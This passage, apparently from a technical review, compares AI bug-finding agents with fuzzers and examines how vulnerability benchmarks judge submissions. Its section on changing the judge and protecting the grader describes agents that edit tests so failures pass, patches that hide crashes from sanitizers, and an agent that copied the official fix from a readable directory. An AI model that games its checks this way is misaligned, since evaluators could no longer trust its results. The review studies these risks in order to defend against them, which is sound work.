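Studies that use the same builds can set different rules. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) used CyberGym builds for 70 tasks to test whether decoy code that only looks vulnerable can waste an agent's time. The agents could compile and run the projects locally, but the prompt forbade automated fuzzers and brute-force input generators. Timeouts and memory leaks alone did not count, although both count on FuzzingBrain-Bench. Differences between these results and others from the same builds may therefore reflect the rules as well as the agents.

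### Changing the search and changing the judge

The student contest lets teams use fuzzers, program analysis and language models. It forbids them from disabling the harness, the tests, the build system or the vulnerable feature to get a passing result. That ban doesn't stop a system from writing extra harnesses for its own search, and the contest's published rules contain nothing about such harnesses.

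Changing how an agent searches is different from changing how its submission is judged. One way to tell which the agent did is to test the submission on a machine the agent has never touched. If the verdict there depends only on the submission, whatever the agent did beforehand was part of the search. Shellphish's annotations and Team Atlanta's altered sanitizers pass this test, because DARPA received only the input bytes and the organisers used their own build.

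The separation is easy to enforce when the agent submits a string of bytes, but much harder in patching benchmarks, where the agent has to edit source code and the tests are often in the same directory tree. A benchmark that accepted agent-written harnesses would have a similar problem, because the agent's code would run inside the program under evaluation. For example, a harness could define a fake version of the target function.

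*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, October 2026) surveys 13 benchmarks and datasets used for patching. Five have been used with language-model agents, five were built for older repair tools, and three are collections of vulnerabilities with no way to run anything. In four of the 13 (PatchAgent, Vul4C, Vul4J and VJBench), the evaluator runs the project's existing tests on the files the agent has edited. An agent that changed or deleted a failing test could therefore turn a failure into a pass, on purpose or by accident.

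Le and colleagues infer this risk from how the four benchmarks work, and it varies between them. PatchAgent gives its agent only three tools and no shell. The other three were designed for repair tools that are not agents, so their designers didn't plan for a system that might rewrite the tests.

Edits to tests can also cause a correct fix to be recorded as a failure. In one of the researchers' trials, an agent correctly fixed a flaw in Fiber, a web framework for the Go language, and improved an existing test to cover it. Fiber's developers had changed the same test in their own fix. When the evaluator tried to add the developers' version, the two edits conflicted, and the evaluator recorded a failure without running the test. In one complete run over the researchers' 112 bugs, such conflicts affected about 32% of cases. A rule against cheating would not have helped, because the agent had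 followed its instructions.

A patch can also defeat the judge without changing the tests or the harness. DARPA's rules forbade patches that start a new process so that the sanitizer misses the crash. They also forbade "fixing" a double free, where a program releases the same memory twice, by removing every call that releases memory. An agent would make both changes in code it is allowed to edit, so file permissions cannot prevent them.

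A judge can be too easy to satisfy even when the agent hasn't changed it. Le and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 patch all 112 bugs. Its patches stopped the known crash in 90.2% of cases but passed the tests that the developers had written for their own fixes in only 60.7%. The researchers give the example of a crash in PHP's `range()` function. One possible patch rejects arguments of mixed types, which stops the crash and passes the older tests. But PHP is meant to accept some of those arguments, and the developers' new test checks that it does. DARPA partly addressed this problem by testing each patch against the crashing inputs from every team as well as its own.

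### Protecting the grader

The basic safeguard is to keep the grader and its files where the agent cannot read or change them. In an early version of Le and colleagues' setup, the agent had full administrator rights, and its instructions told it to look up build information in a directory that also held the official fix. On one PHP bug, the agent's first six actions all involved that directory, and its patch was identical to the official one. The researchers now run the agent as an ordinary user and give it only the files it needs.

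A project's version history can reveal the answer in the same way. Another agent, working on a bug in an HTML-cleaning library, searched the history for a related issue and found a change that matched the official fix. Searching the history is sensible for a programmer, so the evaluator has to remove it beforehand. FuzzingBrain-Bench does this, but SEC-bench keeps the full history and lets its containers connect to outside networks, according to Le and colleagues.

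An evaluator can also rebuild the program from a clean copy of the original source and add only what the agent submitted. This discards anything else the agent left behind, such as changed compiler settings. DARPA tested each patch separately against the original code. Clean rebuilds cause problems when an agent has a legitimate reason to change the build, as the agent in the zlib project did. A benchmark can handle this by letting the agent choose from a list of build options. DARPA's submissions specified a sanitizer from such a list, and the organisers rejected anything not on it.

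In patching benchmarks, the grader should restore the original test files before running them. Le and colleagues restore every file that the developers' new tests will change, which also prevents collisions like the one in Fiber. If a test can't be installed, they recommend that evaluators report this as an evaluation error, separately from patches that fail their tests.

Bug-finding benchmarks can replay each input in a fresh environment. Zhang and colleagues ran every submitted file in a new container without network access and told the agent only whether the file caused a crash and how many distinct crashes the agent had found so far. After the session, a separate program replayed all the saved files, and only those that caused a crash again counted. They set no limit on submissions, but each took 10 to 30 seconds, so an agent submitting one file at a time could make at most about 1,080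 submissions in its three hours.

Audits can catch what these technical measures miss. DARPA recorded the systems' activity and reviewed submissions after the round. It also prohibited conduct that no permission setting could prevent, such as comparing a challenge with the project's public version to see what the organisers had added. CSAW depends more on audits because student teams run their own systems in the qualifying round and upload the results. Each team must freeze a copy of its code before the round, and the organisers rerun it during the audit. The rerun probably won't find exactly the same bugs, since fuzzers and language models behave partly at random. The organisers can replay each submitted crash to confirm it, but the audit gives only rough evidence that the system could have found the crash unaided.

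The table below lists the rules of these benchmarks. The SEC-bench row is based on descriptions by Sheng and colleagues and by Le and colleagues.

| Benchmark | What it fixes | What it permits | What it leaves unstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge final | Supplied harnesses, permitted build options, budgets, organisers' replay | Fuzzing the harnesses, private builds, altered sanitizers, seeds collected earlier | Whether systems may search with private harnesses; how to judge artifacts from challenges without harnesses |
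| FuzzingBrain-Bench V1 | Harness, hidden graded binary, 100 turns, 30 minutes | Reading the source, writing input files with scripts, submitting them one at a time | Whether the agent has the tools to build a private copy; how many signatures are separate bugs |
| CyberGym (2025) | Target bug, builds from before and after the fix | Building and running the program locally, repeated submissions | Any limit on fuzzers or private harnesses in the main task description |
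| SEC-bench | Type and location of the expected crash | Outside network connections, access to the version history | The agent's permissions and what it learns about building the project |
| Student Cyber Reasoning Challenge | Harness, corrected build, crash signature, frozen code for the audit | Fuzzers, program analysis, language models, agents | Whether systems may add harnesses of their own |
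| PatchAgent, Vul4C, Vul4J, VJBench | The project's existing tests, in some cases with a crashing input | Edits to the files on which those tests run | For all but PatchAgent, what an agent may do, since they were not designed for agents |

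## What do comparisons on the same harness show?

A benchmark's rules determine which inputs count, but leave each system a lot of freedom in how it searches for them. Three recent studies ran agents and fuzzers on the same bugs, and the agents did better in all three, though by very different margins. In one study, the agents' system found five times as many bugs as the fuzzer. In another, the agents led by eight bugs, six of which came through harnesses that the fuzzers didn't use.

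### A coding agent and a fuzzer on the same hardware

The largest study used CRSBench, the benchmark for Chin and colleagues' platform OSS-CRS. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) hosts the project. According to OpenSSF's *CRSBench*, fuzzers and agents run on the same harness with the same limits of 16 processor cores, 64 GB of memory and eight hours for each of three trials. Systems that use a language model can also spend up to $30 per trial on the model.

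One competitor was the fuzzer that each project already uses. The other was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the model Claude Opus 4.6 and what OpenSSF describes as "basic bug-finding instructions". OpenSSF's *CRSBench Results* covers 304 vulnerabilities, which divide as follows:

| | Fuzzer found | Fuzzer missed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent found | 74 | 170 | 244 |
| Agent missed | 6 | 54 | 60 |
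| **Total** | **80** | **224** | **304** |

These totals appear to credit a system with a bug if at least one of its three trials found it. That helps the agent more than the fuzzer, because the agent's results were less consistent. On average, the fuzzer found each of its 80 bugs in 2.8 of the three trials, and the agent found each of its 244 in 2.4. With only one trial each, the agent would find about 2.6 times as many bugs as the fuzzer on average, rather than about three times as many.

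Lack of time probably wasn't why the fuzzer lost. OpenSSF reports that the fuzzer took about 28 minutes to trigger a bug, compared with 33 for the agent. If the fuzzer had still been making steady progress late in its eight-hour run, its figure would be much higher.

It is less clear what the agent was free to do. OSS-CRS lets each system compile the target in its own way and with its own instrumentation, and OpenSSF's example command for the Claude Code system names a single harness to attack. Neither rules out private harnesses or fuzzing. A coding agent that can run commands on 16 cores could easily start a fuzzer, and OpenSSF's short description of the agent leaves open whether it did. A private harness could not inflate the score, since every input still has to work on the benchmark's harness. But if the agent did run a fuzzer, some of its 170 exclusive finds might have come from that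 fuzzer starting with better seeds.

OpenSSF also tried a hybrid on the harder bugs, running the agent and the fuzzer at the same time with a shared corpus. The hybrid found 12 of the 54 bugs that both had missed when run separately. Sharing inputs may well have helped, but the hybrid also gave the agent more attempts at these bugs. The agent had already had three, and its results were inconsistent, so more trials of the agent alone might also have found some of the 12. The published results don't include such a run.

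CRSBench is good evidence that a coding agent with simple instructions and about $17 of model time per trial can crash a supplied harness on three times as many of these bugs as the projects' own fuzzers can. But the agent needs a strong model. On 51 vulnerabilities from the AI Cyber Challenge final, Claude Code found 92% with Opus 4.6 and 45% with the smaller Haiku 4.5, both of which are now old models.

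The result may also depend heavily on the choice of bugs. OpenSSF's *Meeting Notes* (2026) describe the benchmark as a mix of AI Cyber Challenge tasks and tasks written by Team Atlanta, the group that won the challenge and now develops OSS-CRS. The full set has 315 vulnerabilities, 192 in Java projects and 123 in C or C++. If the numbers on OpenSSF's chart follow the order of its legend, 195 of the 315, including 104 of the 123 in C or C++, are synthetic, meaning somebody planted them.

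A planted bug can be much easier to find for an agent that reads the source code than for a fuzzer. One of the challenge's practice tasks added a back door to Jenkins, a Java server for building software. The back door runs a command if a web request contains a header called `x-evil-backdoor` whose value has the same cryptographic hash as the phrase "breakin the law". An agent can copy the header and the phrase from the source, while a fuzzer would have to guess both. However, planting bugs removes a bias against fuzzers, because OSS-Fuzz has not already spent years looking for them.

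OpenSSF does not break the results down by language, and the totals allow almost any split. It is possible, though unlikely, that all 170 finds unique to the agent are in Java, in which case the fuzzer would have matched or slightly outperformed the agent in C and C++. There is still good reason to think that Java accounts for a disproportionate part of the gap.

### Why Java bugs are hard for fuzzers

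Java programs rarely have the memory errors that AddressSanitizer catches. Jazzer, the standard Java fuzzer, is based on libFuzzer, but its sanitizers monitor "sinks", which are calls to sensitive operations such as running a system command or opening a file. In the Jenkins example, the sink is the call that runs the command. Jazzer reports a vulnerability only if an input both reaches this call and makes the command begin with "jazze".

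In *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery*, Fleischer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Jazzer on 54 vulnerabilities in 22 projects. They counted a vulnerability as reached when an input got to the sink and as exploited when the sanitizer reported it. With three cores for 12 hours on each harness, Jazzer reached 26 and exploited eight. With 50 cores for 24 hours, about 33 times as much processor time, it reached three more and still exploited eight.

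In half of the tasks, Jazzer reached 95% of its final coverage within 15 minutes. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* attributes Jazzer's failure to find some inputs to a "semantic gap": those inputs need a particular structure and meaning that random changes rarely produce. For example, an attack on code that unpacks archives needs a valid archive containing a malicious path.

Fleischer and colleagues built a system called Gondar to supply such inputs. It first uses CodeQL, GitHub's code analysis tool, to list every call that could be a sink. In the version using OpenAI's GPT-5, this gave 8,262 candidates. Several filters, the last of them an agent, cut the list to 383 while keeping 52 of the 54 real ones. A second agent then reads the code between the harness and a sink and writes a Python script that produces an input. If the input doesn't reach the sink, a debugger shows the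 agent how far it got. A third agent takes inputs that do reach the sink and tries to trigger the sanitizer. Jazzer runs throughout, mutating the agents' inputs and passing on inputs of its own.

The best version of Gondar, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 46 vulnerabilities and exploited 41. With the weakest of the seven models, Gondar still exploited 26. Gondar includes Jazzer, so this compares Jazzer with agents to Jazzer alone.

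The agents and Jazzer clearly exploit more vulnerabilities together than separately. When Fleischer and colleagues switched off the agent that attacks sinks, the GPT-5 version exploited 18 vulnerabilities instead of 37. Jazzer alone exploited eight, so the increase to 18 therefore came from inputs written only to reach the sinks. The full GPT-5 version also found seven vulnerabilities that neither Jazzer nor the agents' inputs exploited separately. For one of these, in the coordination service ZooKeeper, an agent wrote archives that were almost right, and Jazzer's mutations made the remaining changes needed to exploit it.

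For this class of bug, inputs from agents helped Jazzer far more than a 33-fold increase in computing did. That is a narrower claim than "agents beat fuzzers", and ordinary seeds might explain part of the difference. Jazzer started with seeds from OSS-Fuzz where there were any; where there were none, the large run started without seeds. The researchers had built their own harnesses for 19 of the vulnerabilities, so Jazzer may often have had no seeds. Gondar exploited 21 of the 25 vulnerabilities that the large run never reached, and 17 of those 21 needed a complex format such as an archive, an XML document or a Java class file. An engineer setting up a fuzzer for an archive library would normally give it a few archives. No baseline gave Jazzer hand-picked sample files, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap takes an agent to close.

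Gondar also had a hint, because its user specifies the type of vulnerability to look for, and the researchers appear to have specified the types they knew each project contained. In GeoNetwork, which has about a million lines of code, the first scan returned only one candidate call, the right one. All 54 vulnerabilities also belong to the 12 types that Gondar supports.

Two other baselines give a rough idea of how much such information helps. The researchers told a directed version of Jazzer where the vulnerable sinks were, and it exploited 12. A simple agent given the same locations and the vulnerability types, but no fuzzer, exploited 16. Knowing the locations therefore can't account for Gondar's 41. Fleischer and colleagues conclude that Gondar's success comes from how it divides up the problem rather than from the model's raw ability. But the simple agent spent about $19 on model use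 across the whole benchmark, while Gondar spent about $2,950 with the same model. In CRSBench, a newer model with basic instructions and a larger budget did very well without any of Gondar's components, so a simple agent with more to spend might have closed much of the gap.

The two studies are not independent evidence. Members of Team Atlanta worked on both, and both benchmarks draw on the AI Cyber Challenge, so they probably share some bugs.

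### When the system already knows the bug

*PBFuzz* (Zeng, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tests a system of the same name on Magma and gives it much more than a hint about the type of vulnerability. The system gets the location of one bug and the exact condition that Magma's inserted check uses to decide whether an input has triggered that bug. It must then construct an input that makes the condition true.

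One of the bugs is in libxml2, an XML library. A function writes a description of an XML element into a 5,000-byte buffer. It measures the free space, adds a prefix, and then adds the element's name without measuring again. The condition that PBFuzz received is, in effect, that too little space remains for the name after the prefix is added.

The agent, Cursor's command-line coding agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked out that nested declarations would fill the buffer through repeated calls. It wrote a Python function that turns five settings, including nesting depth and name length, into an XML file. Ordinary code then varied the settings without calling the model each time. Of the first 156 files, 19 reached the faulty code and five triggered the bug, with ten levels of nesting and names 70 characters long. AFL++ needed about 20 hours to trigger the same bug and did so in six of ten trials,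 although Magma's seeds already reached the faulty function.

PBFuzz triggered 57 bugs. The best conventional fuzzer triggered 49. It was AFL++ with CmpLog, an option that helps it match values that the program compares. The paper's introduction gives PBFuzz's total as 59, but the abstract and results section give 57, and the table of trigger times has 57 entries for PBFuzz.

PBFuzz triggered six of the 57 bugs without using the fuzzers' harnesses. It triggered one PHP bug through PHP's command-line program and four others through a different harness that it found in PHP's repository. It wrote its own harness for the sixth bug, which was in OpenSSL. On Magma's harnesses, the score is therefore 51 to 49.

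The OpenSSL harness is itself questionable. It reads the data's length from the first eight bytes of the input, so a tiny file can specify an enormous length. A real program that passed a false length would break one of the function's preconditions. Zeng and colleagues defend the use of other harnesses by arguing that newly written code usually has no harness, so the ability to find or write one is valuable. That is a good argument for comparing whole systems, but AFL++ had no chance to find or write its own harness.

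One of the remaining 51 is also doubtful. A second libxml2 bug occurs only when the XML file loads another file from the disk, and PBFuzz created both files. AFL++ produces one stream of bytes, so it cannot create the second file. If the evaluator had replayed only the XML file on a clean machine, the bug would presumably not have appeared, and the score would have been 50 to 49.

The systems also differed in what they knew and how long they ran:

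| System | Location of the bug | Condition that triggers it | Seeds | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBFuzz | yes | yes | Magma's | one trial of up to 30 minutes per target |
| AFLGo and SelectFuzz (directed fuzzers) | yes | no | Magma's | ten trials of 24 hours |
| AFL++ | no | no | Magma's | ten trials of 24 hours |
| G2Fuzz (a fuzzer with seeds from a language model) | no | no | its own | ten trials of 24 hours |

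The location alone seems to have helped little, since AFLGo triggered 41 bugs with it and AFL++ triggered 49 without it. But the condition specified which quantity PBFuzz had to make too large or too small, information that neither AFL++ nor the two directed fuzzers had.

The number of trials favoured the fuzzers, because their totals combine everything they found in ten attempts. PBFuzz might have found more with further attempts, although it was fairly consistent. In a separate test on 23 of the easier bugs, it triggered 18 in all ten runs. The time limits, 30 minutes for PBFuzz and 24 hours for the fuzzers, were less one-sided than they look, because PBFuzz had a separate half-hour for each of 278 targets (a target is one bug paired with one harness), or up to 139 hours in total. PBFuzz also relied on analysing each program beforehand. For OpenSSL this took one to five hours per target,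 and the researchers switched off the analysis tools for targets where it took too long.

Zeng and colleagues tested how well the agent performs without all of PBFuzz's additions. The plain Cursor agent triggered 38 bugs. It triggered 44 when given a signal showing whether each input had reached or triggered the bug, and 47 when also given program-analysis tools, two fewer than AFL++. Only the full system triggered more bugs than AFL++. It adds a fixed workflow, a written memory, and code that tries many settings and is itself a kind of fuzzer.

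The study shows that a system given the condition for a known bug can often build a triggering input within minutes, including for bugs that conventional fuzzers miss in ten days. It provides almost no evidence about finding unknown bugs, because nobody can supply the condition for those. Even for known bugs, PBFuzz's advantage may come largely from having the condition. A fairer test would add a fuzzer that is also given the condition and keeps inputs that bring the program closer to meeting it.

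The individual bugs are more informative than the close totals. AFL++ with CmpLog triggered 11 bugs that PBFuzz missed, and PBFuzz triggered 13 on Magma's harnesses that this version of AFL++ missed. One bug in the image library libtiff requires a file that ends before its declared data does. PBFuzz reached the faulty code 41 times but always wrote complete files, while AFL++ triggered the bug by cutting a file short. PBFuzz did better on a bug in the PDF library Poppler that requires a 19-digit decimal number in a length field. AFL++ had a suitably large number in its list of values to try, but in binary form, which the parser does not accept in that field.

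In the libxml2 case with the second file, PBFuzz made use of the harness's code, which AFL++ also ran but could not read. The harness chooses the parser's options from a hash of the input, so any change to the file may select different options. The agent wrote a generator that adds spaces to the end of the file until the hash selects the right options.

### Equal judging, unequal searching

A shared harness makes the judging equal, because the same file gets the same verdict whichever system submits it. But the harness receives only the finished file, so it doesn't make the search conditions equal. For that, the systems would also have to start with the same information, seeds and tools and have the same resources.

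An agent that knows about the overlong-name bug in the record parser's sealed records can submit one correct file, while a fuzzer that starts from the "Ada" record will almost certainly never get past the checksum. If an engineer gives the fuzzer a valid sealed record and a few lines of code that repair the checksum after each mutation, it may find the overflow within seconds. The harness and the verdict are the same in all three cases, so comparing the first two gives little evidence about whether reading code is a better way to search than mutation.

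*SWE-Test* (2026) measures the effect of one such condition, feedback, on agents alone. The agents have to produce inputs for real C and C++ programs, either without feedback or with the results of running their attempts. Across seven configurations of Claude Code, feedback nearly doubled the average pass rate, from 19.3% to 36.4%. A difference of that size between an agent and a fuzzer could therefore easily come from the search conditions.

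The three comparisons between agents and fuzzers differ in which conditions were unequal:

| Study | What the agent's system had that the main fuzzer lacked | Did the agent's system include fuzzing? | Did every counted input work on the shared harness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRSBench | A language model and up to $30 per trial to spend on it | Not stated | Yes |
| Gondar | The type of vulnerability, a filtered list of sinks, a debugger | Yes, Jazzer | Yes |
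| PBFuzz | The bug's location and trigger condition, program analysis, a debugger | Yes, its own | No, six used other harnesses |

An evaluator could remove some of these differences, for example by giving both sides the same seeds and hints. Others come from how fuzzers and agents work. A fuzzer gains nothing from permission to read the source, and it cannot use a model budget. An agent leaves most of its 16 cores idle while it waits for the model, unless it starts a fuzzer. A ban on fuzzing, like the one Sheng and colleagues set for FuzzingBrain-Bench, takes away a tool that Gondar's results show to be valuable to agents.

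Despite these differences, the results show that Magma's own harnesses can trigger some bugs that fuzzers miss. With those harnesses, PBFuzz triggered 11 bugs that none of the fuzzers in the comparison had triggered. A fuzzer could have found all of them except the one that needed a second file.

The agent concluded that Magma's harnesses could not reach the six bugs found through other harnesses. If that is right, these bugs have counted as misses for every fuzzer tested on Magma's harnesses. But the agent relied mainly on a map of which functions call which, and the study's data contradict its conclusion for at least one bug, which PBFuzz triggered through PHP's command-line program. The paper's table of reaching times shows that G2Fuzz reached the bug's code in nine seconds.

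## How can systems be compared without a common harness?

An evaluator can still compare two systems that use different harnesses if both search the same program and the same people judge what they report. Google runs two such systems on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer that generates JavaScript programs, and BigSleep is an agent that reviews new changes to the engine. Groß counted what each reported between April 2026, when BigSleep's automatic pipeline went live, and the end of September.

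Many copies of Fuzzilli run continuously and usually pick up new code within a few hours. BigSleep runs once a day. Both send their test cases to ClusterFuzz, Google's system for sorting crashes, which files reports in Chrome's bug tracker.

### Why the order changed twice

| Reports counted | Fuzzilli | BigSleep |
|---|---:|---:|
| All reports | 316 | 441 |
| Labelled as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
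| Labelled as vulnerabilities and actionable | 37 | 45 |

BigSleep filed more reports, but only 22% of them carried the vulnerability label, compared with 56% of Fuzzilli's. In its early months, BigSleep reported many configuration and integration faults, which Groß considers legitimate but of little importance for security. For example, V8's mechanism for blocking unsafe flags did not work properly yet.

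Most of Fuzzilli's reports had led to no work by a developer, so its lead among labelled vulnerabilities disappeared when Groß counted only actionable reports. A report was actionable if nobody had marked it as a duplicate or as intended behaviour and at least one fix referred to it. This test removed 79% of Fuzzilli's labelled vulnerabilities and 53% of BigSleep's.

Filtering on the tracker's "fixed" status would not have been enough. ClusterFuzz filed one Fuzzilli report on 11 May and closed it later that day because the test case had stopped crashing, although no developer had touched the report. Another report had probably described the same bug with a slightly different stack trace, so ClusterFuzz did not recognise the two as duplicates. When a developer fixed the bug under the other report, both test cases stopped crashing.

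Requiring a fix that cites the report deals with this, but it can also undercount a tool's finds. If Fuzzilli and BigSleep both report a bug and the fix cites only BigSleep's report, Fuzzilli's find doesn't count. The final gap of eight is small. Its standard error would be about nine if the two counts varied independently and at random, and Groß calls the result roughly a tie.

### Two estimates of the overlap

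The two tools largely found different vulnerabilities. Groß compared the bugs each had reported in production and found an overlap of 25%. Dedicated experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 estimated how many both tools could have found, and put that overlap at roughly 60%.

Groß warns that the production figure tends to be too low. One likely reason is that the tools compete for the same bugs. Suppose a change to V8 contains a bug that either tool could find. If Fuzzilli finds it within hours and a developer fixes it that afternoon, the bug is gone by the time BigSleep reviews the code, and the tracker lists it as found only by Fuzzilli. Two reports of one bug can also look like separate finds if nobody links them.

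An experiment on old bugs avoids this race because it can give each tool the vulnerable version. But it can overstate the overlap, since a language model may have seen a published bug or its fix during training. Even with a 60% overlap, a substantial share of the vulnerabilities could be found by only one tool, and Groß recommends that software vendors use both.

### What a shared tracker controls

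Both tools work on V8 and report to one tracker, so they search the same code over the same months, and the same developers decide what to fix. Both also concentrate on new code, which reduces a problem in FuzzAgent's comparison with OSS-Fuzz, where the older harnesses had been running for years and had nothing left to find.

The tracker doesn't make the searches equal. Only BigSleep reads the changes, Fuzzilli usually gets to new code first, and their computing costs may differ greatly. Groß gives no cost per bug, because Google has done some work to make ClusterFuzz efficient but no similar work on BigSleep. V8 is also an unusual target, because Fuzzilli was built for JavaScript engines and few other programs have a fuzzer so closely fitted to them.

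Even on V8, numbers from separate studies are hard to compare. *Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) describes AFuzz, a system whose agents start from an old bug report, work out the underlying mistake and look for it elsewhere in the code. In about a month on V8, AFuzz found 40 bugs, three of them duplicates. BigSleep's 45 in six months are all fixed vulnerabilities, whereas AFuzz's 40 are bugs of any kind, so AFuzz's higher rate doesn't show that it finds vulnerabilities faster. Four of AFuzz's V8 bugs earned bounties, worth $35,000 in total. AFuzz also found 19 bugs, including one duplicate, in the JavaScript engines of Firefox and Safari.

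One of the V8 bugs shows that two agents can also miss different things. BigSleep had reported a bug in one of V8's compilers, where a count could outgrow its 16-bit field. Starting from that report, AFuzz found the same mistake in another V8 compiler and triggered it with a WebAssembly program containing 66,000 branches to one place. V8 has an assertion that checks this count, but release builds leave it out. The same input therefore fails immediately in a debug build, but is noticed in a release build only if it corrupts memory.

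### When systems write their own oracle

The definition of a bug varies even more when each system can write its own assertions. *Finding Bugs* (matklad, 2026) gives an example from a Rust library for regular expressions. When matching the pattern `.abb|b` against "zabb", an old version returned "b" instead of the whole text. Nothing crashed, and another developer's general-purpose fuzzer had missed the bug because it had no oracle for wrong answers. matklad wrote a small fuzzer for the library, which found a different bug first and then this one. matklad admits that this is weak evidence about fuzzers in general, having known which bug to look for. But it shows that an agent with a good oracle can beat a fuzzer without one, even if the agent's search is no better.

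An agent can write such oracles itself. Anthropic has built an agent that does this for Python code using property-based testing, in which a test states a general rule and a framework generates inputs that might break it. Anthropic's example is a test that every item in a sorted list is no larger than the next. That rule is correct but incomplete, since a sorting function that always returned an empty list would pass. The bugs such an agent can find depend on which rules it writes.

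In December 2026, Anthropic published a test of four ways to find logic bugs with language models. The researchers first tried to detect historical bugs, then looked for unknown ones. The simplest methods worked best. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws in macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists bugs found in macOS, the Rust compiler, Caliptra (a security component for chips) and eBPF, which runs small programs inside the Linux kernel.

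The historical bugs provide a common standard because their correct behaviour has already been established. For the new bugs, somebody has to decide whether the software broke a rule that its developers may never have written down. All four methods use language models, so the ranking compares ways of using a model. It can't show how well a fuzzer would do if it were given the same rules to check.

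### CODE-AUGUR's assertions

CODE-AUGUR, a system from the National University of Singapore, gives an agent's rules to a fuzzer. In *Code-Augur* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a threat model describing what an attacker controls, then reviews the code. When the agent thinks a piece of code is unsafe, it records a possible bug. When it thinks the code is safe, it must write the assumption behind that judgement into the source as an assertion.

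An ordinary fuzzer, such as libFuzzer or Jazzer, then looks for an input that breaks the assertion. If the assertion compares two numbers, the fuzzer can use extra counters to track how close each run came to breaking it. After a violation, the agent decides whether it has found a bug or made a wrong assumption. If the assumption was wrong, the agent corrects it.

Luo and colleagues illustrate this with a bug in Little CMS, a colour-management library. A crafted file declares 13 colour channels where the library expects one, and a wildcard value lets the file past the check for this mismatch. Nothing crashes at first because the library only stores the two numbers. Later, another function reads 13 channels from a four-byte buffer. An assertion that the two numbers are equal fails when the library stores them, a point that is much easier for a fuzzer to reach.

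A broken assertion counts as a bug only if CODE-AUGUR produces an input that reproduces the problem on the original program. In the benchmark runs, that input had to work through a supplied harness. The agent's assertions therefore helped the search without changing what counted as a bug.

The paper's main claim is that CODE-AUGUR found 34% to 370% more bugs than two other systems, Claude Code and Atlantis, the AI Cyber Challenge winner. The researchers ran all three with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and with DeepSeek V4 Pro on two benchmarks. One contains 39 vulnerabilities from the AI Cyber Challenge. The other has 24 that became public between February and April 2026. Each cell below gives the known bugs found, then the new ones:

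| Benchmark and model | CODE-AUGUR | Claude Code | Atlantis |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI Cyber Challenge, Claude | 33 + 26 | 32 + 12 | 25 + 11 |
| AI Cyber Challenge, DeepSeek | 29 + 22 | 29 + 7 | 21 + 14 |
| Recent bugs, Claude | 8 + 50 | 10 + 26 | 9 + 20 |
| Recent bugs, DeepSeek | 9 + 40 | 8 + 11 | 8 + 2 |

The percentages are correct. The 34% compares CODE-AUGUR's 59 bugs with Claude Code's 44 in the top row. The 370% comes from the bottom row, where CODE-AUGUR found 47 bugs and Atlantis found 10 on the projects that both could run. But CODE-AUGUR and Claude Code each found 79 known bugs over the four rows. CODE-AUGUR's whole advantage over Claude Code comes from new bugs, of which it found 138 and Claude Code found 56.

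Those new bugs are harder to count. Luo and colleagues treated two crashes as the same bug if the top three locations in their stack traces matched, so one mistake can count several times, as on FuzzingBrain-Bench. With Claude, 37 of CODE-AUGUR's 50 new bugs on the recent benchmark are in four versions of gpsd, a program that reads GPS receivers. Some may be the same mistake in more than one version. Without gpsd, Claude Code would lead the Claude row by 33 bugs to 19, although 24 of its 33 are new bugs in a single 3D-model library. With DeepSeek, CODE-AUGUR would still lead without gpsd, by 24 to 16.

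A better argument for CODE-AUGUR is its breadth. Across both models, it found new bugs in 12 of the 13 program versions in the recent benchmark, while Claude Code did so in five. It also cost more, averaging $45 per audit with Claude, against $16 for Claude Code.

Neither competitor is a plain fuzzer, so the percentages don't show how CODE-AUGUR compares with one. The researchers report that, of the 217 bugs CODE-AUGUR found across the four rows, the agent found 101 by reviewing code, broken assertions led to 75, and the fuzzer found 41 through ordinary crashes. These figures don't show how many of the 75 the system would have missed without assertions. Measuring that would require a run with the assertions switched off.

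*The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier*, a commentary on the system, objects that an assertion can only be as good as the model's understanding of the code. In gpsd, for example, the agent had assumed that a receiver never reports more than 184 satellites, the size of the program's array. A later input legitimately exceeded this limit, because one manufacturer's receivers can report 230. The violation did expose a fault, since the array was too small, and the developers enlarged it.

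### Bugs that maintainers accept

Without a common harness or oracle, these studies count the distinct bugs that maintainers accept. This measure lets an evaluator compare a crash from a fuzzer with a logic flaw that an agent found by reading. It also removes most false crashes, and an agent can't raise its score just by writing stricter assertions.

For example, Luo and colleagues ran CODE-AUGUR on seven open-source projects without a designated harness and allowed it to report logic flaws. They checked the results by hand and counted 22 new vulnerabilities. Maintainers had fixed 15 of them and confirmed one more. One of these 16 lets users of chisel, a tunnelling program, bypass its access rules, which no crash-based benchmark would have counted.

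Acceptance shows that a maintainer agreed there was something to fix, but not how serious the problem was. One of the 15 fixed "vulnerabilities" makes gpsd silently discard some position data. In *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?*, Keles (2026) describes filing more than 500 bug reports in a month, personally checking as many as possible, and then wondering whether the bugs mattered if billions of people had never run into them.

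The number of distinct bugs also depends on how maintainers organise their work. After the first report about too many satellites in gpsd, the developers patched one loop within a day. Five days later they limited the number of satellites in about ten receiver drivers, and further fixes followed over four months. An evaluator could count one mistake, three rounds of fixes or more than ten faulty drivers. A tool that reports each driver separately would score better on some of these counts than one that explains the common cause in a single report.

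Delays in fixing bugs can also distort the comparison. Groß's count, published on 27 October, included reports up to 30 September, so developers had less than four weeks to fix the last bugs reported. The delay can be much worse when a tool finds bugs quickly. According to a ProPublica story that Techdirt republished in August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was finding bugs faster than Microsoft could patch them. In April, it found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software. If developers can fix only 50 bugs a month, a count of fixed bugs can't distinguish a tool that finds 100 from one that finds 200.

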